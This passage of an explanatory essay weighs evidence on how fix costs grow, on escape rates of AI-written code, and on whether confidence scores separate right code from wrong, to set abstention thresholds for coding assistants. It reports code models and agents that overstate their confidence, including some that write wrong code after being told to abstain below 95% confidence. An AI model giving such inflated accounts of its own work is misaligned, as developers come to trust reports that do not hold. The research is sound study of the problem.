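The ninth source is the largest and supports the claim least. In 1998, Willis and colleagues tabulated the effort to fix more than 66,000 defects at Hughes Aircraft. Parts of the tables are hard to read, but they indicate that the effort does not always grow exponentially and can fall from one phase to the next.

Some of the highest ratios come from engineers at large companies. At online workshops, participants from IBM put the cost ratio between early fixes and fixes after delivery at 1 to 117 for large projects, and participants from Toshiba put it at 1 to 137. They supplied no raw data. Their estimates deserve some weight because they are experienced with this kind of project, but it is unclear whether the figures describe typical defects or memorable ones.

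There is also good reason to expect fixes to cost somewhat more over time. The software author Steve McConnell argues that changing one sentence in a requirements document can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. Fixing the late fee became more work in this way once the waiver function and the monthly report depended on it. In Computer Things, Wayne describes an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the slowest bugs to fix, at six days or more, included poor performance of the whole system and unexpected interactions between features. Wayne thinks such problems are easier to catch during requirements and design, and tentatively accepts that late bugs cost more.

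McConnell's argument applies to mistakes that other work builds on. Nothing else depends on a misspelled error message, so it should take about as long to fix late in a project as early. Data from NASA's Johnson Space Center are consistent with this: certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, a 25% increase.

The cost of late fixes can also be contained on a large system. Walker Royce studied a million-line, safety-critical missile defence system on which design changes took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. The cost of fixes in those later phases rose only slowly. Boehm attributed this to a process that dealt with the riskiest architectural decisions first. The factor of two compares two kinds of change, so it isn't strictly a growth factor, but it is hard to reconcile with a 100-fold rise.

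Even accurate records can overstate the effect of delay. One commenter on Bossavit's essay points out that bugs that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any fix is hard. A mistake in a simple loop that adds up numbers will be noticed at once, while a bug in a version that splits the work between processors may cause a failure only rarely. The second bug would probably have been expensive to fix even on the first day.

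If a company wants to know how much it would save by finding bugs earlier, it matters whether production errors are expensive because they are old or because they were always difficult. The distinction matters less for an abstention threshold, which depends on what those errors cost, whatever the reason.

### The 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most of the teams worked in the United States and Mexico, on products such as banking systems, consumer applications, design tools and medical devices. The median project had six people, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code.

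All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers who use it log their working time with a stopwatch tool and check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes before colleagues inspect it. They also record the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The paper discloses that two of its four authors worked at the institute.

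The researchers calculated the fix time for a defect by dividing the time logged on a task by the number of defects found in it:

fix time = time spent on the task / number of defects found

The time is the total for everyone who worked on the task, excluding interruptions. If three people spend 30 minutes inspecting a design and find nine defects, the task takes 90 minutes, or 10 minutes per defect. This covers finding the defect, preparing a fix and checking it. Developers also logged a separate fix time for each defect, but those entries left out work such as meetings and running tests.

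The results below are in minutes. Nine out of ten defects took no longer than the 90th percentile.

| Phase of the mistake | Phase of the fix | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements | Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Requirements | Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| Requirements | System test | 24 | 126 |
| Design | Design review | 11 | 37 |
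| Design | System test | 13 | 40 |
| Design | Acceptance test | 14 | 44 |
| Coding | Code review | 10 | 35 |
| Coding | System test | 13 | 47 |
| Coding | Acceptance test | 16 | 60 |

For coding mistakes, the median cost of a fix rose by 30% between code review and system test, which checks the whole program, and by 60% between code review and acceptance testing. The 90th percentile rose at almost the same rate. An assistant's wrong guess about a column's unit would normally be a coding mistake.

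Requirements mistakes took longer to fix when they were found later. The median fix time roughly doubled by system test, and the 90th percentile tripled. The range covering the middle half of fix times grew even more, to 108 minutes in system test, so at least a quarter of the defects found then took 108 minutes or longer. In requirements review, three quarters took 33 minutes or less.

The researchers grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose, then used the Scott-Knott method to compare fix times between later phases. The method splits the phases into two sets at the point where their average fix times differ most. A split counted only if a resampling test gave 99% confidence that the difference was not due to chance, and a random fix from the slower set took longer than one from the faster set at least 60% of the time. This second measure works like AUROC.

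Only one division passed. Mistakes from the planning phase took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit test, a threefold increase. The rise for requirements mistakes did not pass, perhaps because the groups were varied and small, since a combination of phases needed only 30 defects to be included. The tables are therefore consistent with modest growth in fix time, especially for requirements mistakes, but a typical 40-fold or 100-fold rise during these projects would have been obvious.

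The paper has some numerical errors. It gives the greatest increase for requirements problems as 2.16 to 4.37 times, but those figures do not appear in its tables. It also reports excluding projects with fewer than 30 defects, although a quarter of the remaining projects had 28 or fewer. These errors do not account for the large gap between its results and Boehm's curve.

### How far the result reaches

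Menzies and colleagues' definition of the delayed issue effect is demanding because it requires a late fix to cost more than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. If the cost grew by half at each step, fixes in five phases would cost 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 units. The last fix would cost five times as much as the first, which would matter to a company, but it would not meet the definition because the earlier fixes total 8.1. However, the statistical comparison did not use this definition. It could have detected much smaller increases, but mostly found none.

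Dividing a task's time equally among its defects can make late fixes look slower than they were, because a long test run that finds a single defect assigns all its time to that defect. The researchers accepted this bias, and since it would exaggerate any increase, the small increases they found are more convincing. The division also hides differences within a task. If a session finds a typo that takes 2 minutes and a wrong unit that takes 58, each is recorded as taking 30, so the slowest defects appear to take less time than they did.

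Rare, very expensive defects are a bigger problem, because the error cost is an average, while the study reports medians and 90th percentiles. Suppose 95% of late defects take as long to fix as early ones and 5% take 100 times as long. A random late fix would then take longer than a random early one only about 52.5% of the time, well short of the 60% that the comparison required. The median would barely change, but the average late fix would take almost six times as long as the average early one (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95). The paper correctly argues that costly outliers would appear in the upper percentiles if they were common, but even rare outliers can dominate an average.

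The sample also leaves out the conditions in which people most expect the cost of a fix to rise steeply. Most of the projects were short, so even a defect that lasted from start to finish was usually only a few months old. The researchers looked for the effect in subsets, but the largest contained 17 and 12 projects, too few for a firm conclusion. They also did not separate serious defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation such as comments and messages.

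The teams' working method probably also helped. They removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so less code was built on early mistakes. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly records work and is too small a change to eliminate the effect if it were universal. Computer Things calls the method heavyweight and treats it as a reason for caution. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about projects that work differently, such as those where a team merges an agent's changes after a quick look.

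The records stop at delivery, which is their most important gap for abstention. The researchers reply that the older curves already rise steeply before delivery, so a real effect should have appeared in their data. This is a strong argument against Boehm's curve as a general law, but only weak evidence about the jump in cost at delivery, when a fix may require a new release, calls to customers and corrections to stored data. Baziuk's Nortel report compared costs before and after delivery, so data from the 171 projects can't confirm or refute its findings.

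### A second set of logs

A later dataset makes it possible to examine individual fixes. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes records from 45 projects carried out between 2010 and 2017, including 35,367 defects. It analyzes how long tasks took, but not the defects. Derek Jones, an analyst of software engineering data, analyzed those separately in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*.

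Jones plotted the fix times of about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. A mistake found four phases later would take twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later, and a mistake found nine phases later would take three times as long. The fit assumes that neighbouring phases are equally far apart, and Jones had to decide which smaller phases to group together. Jones expects that a more careful model might change the shape of the curve but would probably keep the upward trend.

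Jones sees a trend, while the study of 171 projects mostly found no clear difference. Their results are still similar, because both put typical growth during development at a factor of about one to three. Jones calls claims of growth by orders of magnitude discredited folklore.

This is a weak replication, though, because the projects used the same Team Software Process, their records came from the same institute's collection, and some projects may be in both studies. The safety-critical team also recorded every detected mistake, including many that took less than five minutes to fix. Other teams would probably have fixed those without recording them, which would raise their average recorded fix time. Jones knew of only one other dataset on the distance between mistake and detection, a tiny one with counts but no fix times.

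Jones also suggests measuring that distance by how much other code depends on the mistake. This suits coding agents better than phases do, since an agent can design, write and test a change in one afternoon. The late fee had no dependents when the agent wrote it and two by the time someone noticed. A wrong value in a shared library might have hundreds within a week. None of these records include the number of dependents, so they cannot show how much each one adds to the cost of a fix.

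### Repair effort and damage

All these studies measure repair effort, the work of finding a defect, fixing it and checking the fix. The error cost also includes damage, what users and the company lose because the software did the wrong thing. Damage can far exceed repair effort, as it did at Moonwell, where a single missing conversion caused the whole loss.

Microsoft had a much larger failure in November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect in Windows disabled many of the servers that customers use to reach their email and other Microsoft 365 services. The defect affected only a configuration that the email service used. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft insisted AI had not caused the outage.

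*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect made parts of a program wait for each other until a server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

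On November 12, three ordinary conditions coincided. Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the video-meeting service Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use reached its daily peak. When a server failed, automatic systems sent its traffic to the next one, which hit the same bug. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next.

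The age of the bug made the repair harder. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that engineers tried undoing recent updates, which had no effect because the fault was months old. They began deploying a fix about 15 hours after recognizing the problem. The fix was a small update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. If a load test on newer machines had exposed the bug in July, Microsoft could probably have withdrawn the update with its usual tools.

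Nobody noticed any damage for three months, and then most of the servers went down within two hours. A curve that rises smoothly with a bug's age would not have predicted this. The damage depended on how many people relied on the servers, whether the load would trigger the bug, and how quickly engineers could reverse it. Microsoft's outage is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how many hidden bugs never cause trouble. But it shows that a low growth factor for repair effort does not justify assigning a low error cost to code that many people depend on.

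The same distinction helps explain why people disagree about the rule of 100. Someone who remembers an outage may be counting lost business, while someone reading a developer's time log sees only the hours spent on the fix, so both can be right about the same bug.

### The range the records allow

For repair effort alone, the records support these growth factors:

| Defects and projects | Growth factor | Evidence |
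|---|---|---|
| Non-critical defects at NASA, early to late in the project | 1.25 | Averages, without the underlying data |
| Coding mistakes in mostly small projects, code review to acceptance test | 1.6–1.7 | Time logs from the 171 projects |
| Requirements mistakes in the same projects, requirements review to integration or system test | 1.8–3 | The same logs, with wide variation |
| All mistakes in one safety-critical project, one phase away to four or nine | 2–3 | Jones's fitted curve |
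| Errors in large projects, requirements to late testing | 40–100 | Boehm's curves, without the underlying data |
| Errors in large projects, early phases to after delivery | 117–137 | Estimates from IBM and Toshiba engineers |

A company with a small program and careful reviews can reasonably use a factor below 3 for mistakes it catches before release. Neither set of time logs covers fixes after release. For those fixes, a factor of 3 is a cautious extrapolation if the mistake is an isolated coding error, but a mistaken requirement in a large system could take far more work to fix. The figures above 40 are too poorly documented to use as a default, but the logs from small projects cannot rule them out for large ones.

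In the late fee example, a failed test counted as 2 units and a production error as either 6 or 100, which is 3 or 50 times as much. Six units would be reasonable for a wrong label on an internal screen, where a developer corrects the code and nobody has lost anything. For the late fee, 6 units might cover correcting the code but not the damage from six weeks of wrong invoices, which would have to come to 94 units to justify the higher figure. The company can estimate that damage from the number of overdue invoices and the size of the fee, without knowing how fast repair effort grows.

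## Repository and production data: what happens to AI-written errors after merging

The 5% escape rate in the late fee example was an assumption. The older project records don't provide a measured rate for AI-written code, because they predate coding agents and mostly stop at delivery. In public repositories, researchers can follow AI-written code after it is merged and see what developers later did to it. Much of this research uses code that agents wrote before August 2025, so it describes older models than those now in use.

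### Issues that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. They identified AI-written commits by the traces that five assistants leave in a project's history, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting the tool as co-author. The study misses most code that developers paste in from a chat window, because it usually leaves no such trace.

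For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis tools on the changed files before and after the commit. These tools look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The researchers attributed a warning to the commit if it was new and pointed to a line that the commit had changed. This gave 484,366 issues, and 9.1% of commits introduced at least one. Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly references to undefined variables, and 4.7% were security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one warning in seven was a false alarm.

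Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. This share varied little with age, from 21.3% for issues less than three months old to 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Developers may remove most issues early and rarely return to the rest, but the age groups also differ in their projects and tools.

The 22.7% is the share of already committed issues that remain, most of which are smells, so it is not an escape rate. It may also overstate how often issues were repaired, because an issue counts as resolved if someone deleted the whole file. The researchers searched every branch, so some issues may have disappeared only because nobody merged them. They had no human-written code for comparison, so the figure doesn't show whether AI-written issues last unusually long.

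Static analysis would also miss the wrong late fee, because adding 25 to a number is valid code. An undefined variable is much easier to notice, since the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. Even so, an undefined variable that the agent Devin introduced into the open-source project Firecrawl remained for 42 days.

### Fixes and reverts

A later fix is better evidence of a real error, because somebody thought the error worth repairing. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five agents for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, a later pull request labelled as a fix changed at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgments, to keep only the cases where the later change repaired something in the earlier one, and the share fell to 4.5%.

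Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests later had a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But the study didn't cover errors that took longer than 30 days to find, so it would have missed an error like the wrong late fee, which went unnoticed for six weeks.

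Without the verification step, ordinary activity can be mistaken for repair. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company opened a bug fix within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened new feature requests 4.8 points more often. The developers were busier overall, and the remaining 0.5-point difference could easily be chance.

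Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are harder to interpret. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reports that 11.5% of human pull requests were reverted within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan looked for commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file and whose message suggested a revert. This method can apparently count commits that undo someone else's change to that file, and it misses errors that developers rewrite without mentioning a revert. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from repositories outside the human comparison group, so the low Codex rate may partly reflect projects where people rarely revert anything.

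### How long agents' code lasts

Other researchers measure survival, the time until somebody changes or deletes a line. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. By the end of 2025, developers and agents had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with every pull request weighted equally. Within the same repository, an agent's line was 17% less likely than a human's to be modified at any given moment. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

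*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) also found no clear difference in overall survival between agents' and human lines, in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. The reasons for the changes did differ, with bug fixes altering 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on method by running 88 versions of the comparison on lines from their earlier study. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the size of the difference varied, but its direction almost never changed. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified each commit's purpose.

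A modestly higher repair rate for agents' code is still plausible, because *Who Finishes the Job?* reached a similar result by checking individual fixes. Survival alone is weak evidence that code is free of errors, because code may also last when nobody uses it or nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

Xia and Miller found that for every 10-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, the modification rate of agents' lines relative to human lines rose by about 6%. This association may not be causal, since projects that skip reviews may have other weak practices. But it suggests a company shouldn't apply an escape rate from a project with stricter reviews to its own code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

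### Production code at Google

Google can follow a code change through more of its history than researchers who rely on public repositories can. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million changes that Google's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026, and analyzed code quality in the C++ changes. Google's tools recorded where each piece of code came from as developers wrote it, so the researchers didn't have to infer authorship from commit messages. They could also follow AI-written code that people later edited.

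AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Reviewers left 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting the code. This suggests that AI code contained more errors and that builds and reviewers caught more of them. If build failures tracked all wrong changes and reverts tracked all escaped errors, the escape rate for AI code would be about 30% lower than for human code (0.9/1.3 = 0.69). Both assumptions are unsafe because an error like the wrong late fee would build without trouble, and nobody would revert it until they noticed the missing money.

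The median AI-written change was also larger, at 89 lines compared with 33 for human changes, and larger changes create more opportunities for build failures and reviewer objections. The researchers say they compared changes of similar size from the same month and part of the company, and controlled for author or team where they could. However, they call the charted ratios for builds, reverts and comments unadjusted, so size may explain part of the gap. The study also could not rule out that developers give AI different kinds of work.

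Resource use rose gradually. The researchers compared about 6,000 mostly AI-written functions with a similar number of mostly human-written ones that had undergone similar amounts of editing. They measured each function's share of the application's computing power. Over the year, that share grew to 1.31 times its starting level for AI-written functions and 1.25 times for human-written ones. For memory, the figures were 1.36 and 1.25. AI-written code used about twice as many loops and relied less on Google's optimized shared libraries. Developers have little reason to revert code that gives the right answer slowly, so it can keep using extra resources for years without appearing in any count of defects.

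### From fix rates to an escape rate

Studies of merged code miss the errors that tests and reviewers stopped, which an escape rate also has to count. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines some of these errors using transcripts of Claude's work on a codebase written entirely by AI. In 105 episodes of writing code, tests exposed faulty program logic four times, errors in the tests themselves eight times, and tests that no longer matched a correct change three times. Errors that Claude fixes before committing its work don't appear in the commit history. The sample is small, and it can't show how many errors the tests missed.

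The threshold depends heavily on how many wrong changes tests and reviewers stop before merging, which the fix rate doesn't measure. Suppose that 4.5 of every 100 merged changes are wrong, as the verified fixes suggest, and that merged changes go straight into production. If tests and reviewers stopped another 18 wrong changes, the escape rate is 4.5/22.5, or 20%. If they stopped 85.5, it is 4.5/90, or 5%. With a production error costing 100 units, as in the late fee example, the threshold would be 0.96 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. The company therefore needs to count failed tests and rejected changes as well as later repairs, and even then it will miss errors that nobody has found.

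### Surveys of outages

Managers report much more trouble than the repository data suggest. In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging technology and so benefits from concern about bugs.

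The 81% is a share of companies, not a count of the changes that caused incidents. A company that merges 10,000 AI-written changes in six months and has one resulting outage would count the same as a company with 50 outages. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI was to blame, and the headline figure isn't compared with incidents from human-written code. The survey is evidence that managers at companies with complex, critical software are worried, but it doesn't provide an escape rate or an error cost.

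### Whether cheap AI repair flattens the cost curve

Agents already write many of the fixes to AI-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent responsible for the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while people opened 27.4%. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. But the agent that wrote a fix may not have found the bug, so a late fix could still take much more work than an early one, even if an agent can write it in minutes. For example, a developer may have spent a day tracing a wrong total before asking an agent to change one line.

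Human repair work doesn't seem to be disappearing either. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, human commits in the following month had about 9% higher odds of being repairs. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. Repairs that take little effort may therefore be removing mostly the issues that matter least.

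These studies count issues, lines or fixes, but none measures the cost of a single wrong guess. One fix may take two minutes while another takes two weeks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo old repairs and compare the effects on code quality over several releases, but they have not yet reported results. It is still unknown whether AI repair flattens the cost curve.

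Suppose, in the late fee example, that agents halve the cost of every repair and abstaining still costs 1 unit. If a production error costs 6 units, all of it repair, the average error cost falls from 2.95 to 1.48 and the threshold drops from 0.66 to 0.32. If a production error costs 100 units, of which 94 are damage from wrong invoices, the average falls only from 7.65 to 6.18 and the threshold from 0.87 to 0.84. In that case the curve becomes steeper, because a production error now costs 97 times as much as a failed test, up from 50 times.

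The same tools may also reduce the work that abstaining creates, because the developer who takes over the job can use them too. If they halve that work as well, the threshold for the first kind of error returns to 0.66, and the threshold for the second rises to 0.92. The assistant should then abstain more often than before when a wrong guess could do lasting damage, even though every bug has become easier to fix.

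## Benchmark tests: can confidence scores separate right code from wrong?

Whether an assistant can apply a threshold such as 0.87 depends on how well its confidence scores separate right code from wrong. Researchers measure this on benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests that decide whether each answer is right. They compare each answer's confidence score with whether it passed the tests. The results range from little better than chance to an AUROC of about 0.87, depending on the source of the score and the kind of task.

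### Four sources of confidence

Suppose a language model writes a line of code as four tokens, or fragments of text, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99. The average is 0.89, the geometric mean is 0.87 and the lowest is 0.60, and any of these can be the line's confidence score. A related measure, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. These scores take almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. But they measure how predictable the text is, and wrong code can be very predictable. After `amount +`, a model may give `25` a probability close to 1 even if that number is wrong for the unit the column uses.

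Measuring agreement among samples takes more work. The assistant writes perhaps ten programs for the same task, and its confidence is the share that behave like the one it would deliver. Deciding which programs count as the same is hard, since two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that models built to compare the meaning of sentences put most programs in a single group, because they could not tell apart programs that behaved differently. The team therefore asked a language model whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. Other researchers run the programs and compare the results.

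The other two sources, a percentage the assistant states and a second model's judgement, also work with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

### Twenty-three measures on small models

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Seventeen of their measures use the generated code and are based on token probabilities, agreement among samples or a judge model. Another six use only the model's response to the prompt before it writes any code.

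On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks of short Python functions, the best of the 17 measures for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no measure was consistently the best. The judge scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Most results for the prompt-only measures were close to chance, and the highest was 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+.

Average token confidence was usually above 0.90 for both right and wrong programs. On HumanEval+, right programs averaged only about one percentage point higher. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that call functions from 139 software libraries, wrong programs averaged higher than right ones for two models, CodeLlama (0.956 versus 0.943) and Qwen2.5-Coder (0.920 versus 0.897).

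Rathnasuriya and Yang then kept only the most confident programs, as a threshold would. On MBPP+, this helped some models. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 46% overall to 66% in its most confident tenth, while OpenCoder's stayed at 71%. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder each had no correct programs in their most confident tenth, which was 114 programs per model. A random 114 would have included about seven correct programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder. Even CodeLlama's most confident quarter contained no correct programs.

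Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 8% of the BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-Coder, although the two did about equally well on the simpler benchmarks. Some of Qwen2.5-Coder's failures may therefore come from truncated or badly formatted output, which a model can generate with high confidence. If so, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary logic errors, but a threshold on token confidence would still have let those programs through.

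Further training doesn't necessarily help confidence scores separate right code from wrong. After training to follow instructions, OpenCoder's average confidence in wrong programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in AUROC. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC did improve, but only from 0.44 to 0.57.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which carried no penalty. In their printed example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and OpenCoder answered with code that checks for a sum of two squares. The paper reports the same pattern in the other models but gives no refusal rate, so this is weaker evidence than the AUROC results. It also doesn't show whether the models judged their confidence poorly or failed to act on it, which behavioural experiments test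 directly.

These are small, fairly old models that write one function at a time, and the paper does not show whether larger commercial models behave the same way. In the same paper, the internal activations of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder differed between passing and failing programs. The models may therefore hold some information about correctness that is not reflected in their token probabilities.

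### Why recalibration barely helps

If overconfidence were the only problem, a team could correct it by comparing past scores with results and learning, for example, that code scored 0.95 is right only 60% of the time. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to success rates. They measured the outcome with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a right program counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

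Recalibration lowered CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench from 0.856 to 0.061, but it did so by in effect replacing the confidence scores with the base rate. CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the tasks, and predicting 6.5% for every program also gives a Brier score of 0.061 (0.065 × 0.935). Across all the models on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, the best recalibrated confidence score had an error only 4% lower than always predicting the base rate.

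An example with two assistants shows what this means for abstaining. Each writes 1,000 patches, of which 700 are right. Each gives a quarter of its patches a confidence of 0.96, a quarter 0.84, a quarter 0.60 and a quarter 0.40, so its average confidence, 0.70, matches its success rate. One, the informed assistant, gives scores that match the share of right patches in each quarter, while the other assigns the same scores at random.

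| Threshold | Patches delivered | Wrong, informed scores | Selective risk, informed | Wrong, random scores | Selective risk, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 300 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 750 | 150 | 20% | 225 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 150 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 10 | 4% | 75 | 30% |

With random scores, raising the threshold to 0.90 withholds three quarters of the patches, and the rest are wrong at the same rate as before. If a wrong patch costs 7.65 units and an abstention costs 1, as in the late fee example, the threshold is 0.87. At that threshold, the total cost is 827 units for the informed assistant and 1,324 for the random one. Withholding every patch would cost 1,000 units, so using the random scores is worse than never delivering a patch.

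Recalibrating the random scores would set them all to 0.70, so any threshold would deliver either all the patches or none. That single score can still help a company decide whether to use the assistant for this kind of work at all.

Thresholds work much better when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *ContractRL* (2026) describes a system that repairs faulty tool calls, the structured requests through which a model runs other software. Raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 cut selective risk from 7.2% to 3.0% and coverage from 95% to 67%. At 0.90, selective risk was 1.7% and coverage was 40%.

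Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 is worthwhile if an error costs at least 5.8 times as much as an abstention, because about 17% of the additional repairs withheld were wrong. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 is worthwhile only if that ratio exceeds 20, because only about 5% of the additional repairs withheld were wrong. At a ratio of 7.65, 0.80 is therefore the best of the three settings.

### Comparing what programs do

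Scores based on how code behaves have separated right code from wrong better than token probabilities have. Bouchard and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competition problems. Token-based scores had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.80, while scores based on functional agreement between generated programs reached 0.83 to 0.87.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also measures how much the programs' behaviour differs. The method runs ten programs on the same ten inputs. The distance between two programs is roughly the share of inputs on which their results differ, with adjustments for crashes. The main score adds up the distances between the program the user would see and the alternatives, weighting each group of identical programs by its share of the sample.

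Suppose an assistant writes ten versions of the late fee code. Six produce identical invoices, including the version it would deliver. Three others differ from that version on one of ten invoices, and the last differs on all ten. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. If the three had differed on all ten invoices and the last on only one, it would be 0.31. The fraction of versions that differ on any invoice would be 0.4 in both cases.

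On LiveCodeBench, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.5. Computing it took about 5.7 seconds per task with GPT-4o-mini. However, He and colleagues created the inputs by altering the benchmark's own test cases, and a company may have no such cases for new code. When they generated inputs without those test cases, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

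The same model's AUROC on BigCodeBench was only 0.67. Many of those tasks have several valid outputs, so two correct programs can disagree. He and colleagues had to compare programs by whether they met conditions in the specification instead of by their exact outputs. Everyday programming tasks often have several valid outputs too.

*Code-MUE* (2026), which also compares programs by running them, reports that withholding the most uncertain answers significantly reduced error rates. These results don't contradict those for the small models, because the models and most of the tasks differ, and Rathnasuriya and Yang's agreement measures don't appear to compare programs by running them. LiveCodeBench mixes easy and hard problems, so a score can do well there partly because it tracks difficulty. It may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the problems are equally hard.

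A more basic weakness of agreement is that all the samples may share a wrong assumption. If all ten versions of the late fee code wrongly assume that the column holds dollars, they agree on every invoice and the measured uncertainty is zero. These scores are therefore better at catching mistakes that vary between attempts than mistakes about a fact the model never checked.

### Agents predicting their own success

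Repeating a 15-minute repository edit ten times takes a lot of computation, so a stated confidence estimate is more practical. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks that require changes to about four files on average. For each patch, a second agent built on the same model explored the changed repository and estimated the probability that the patch was right. In a separate test, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

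| Model | Predicted success, ordinary review | Predicted success, bug search | Actual success | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | about 61% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | about 62% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | about 47% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

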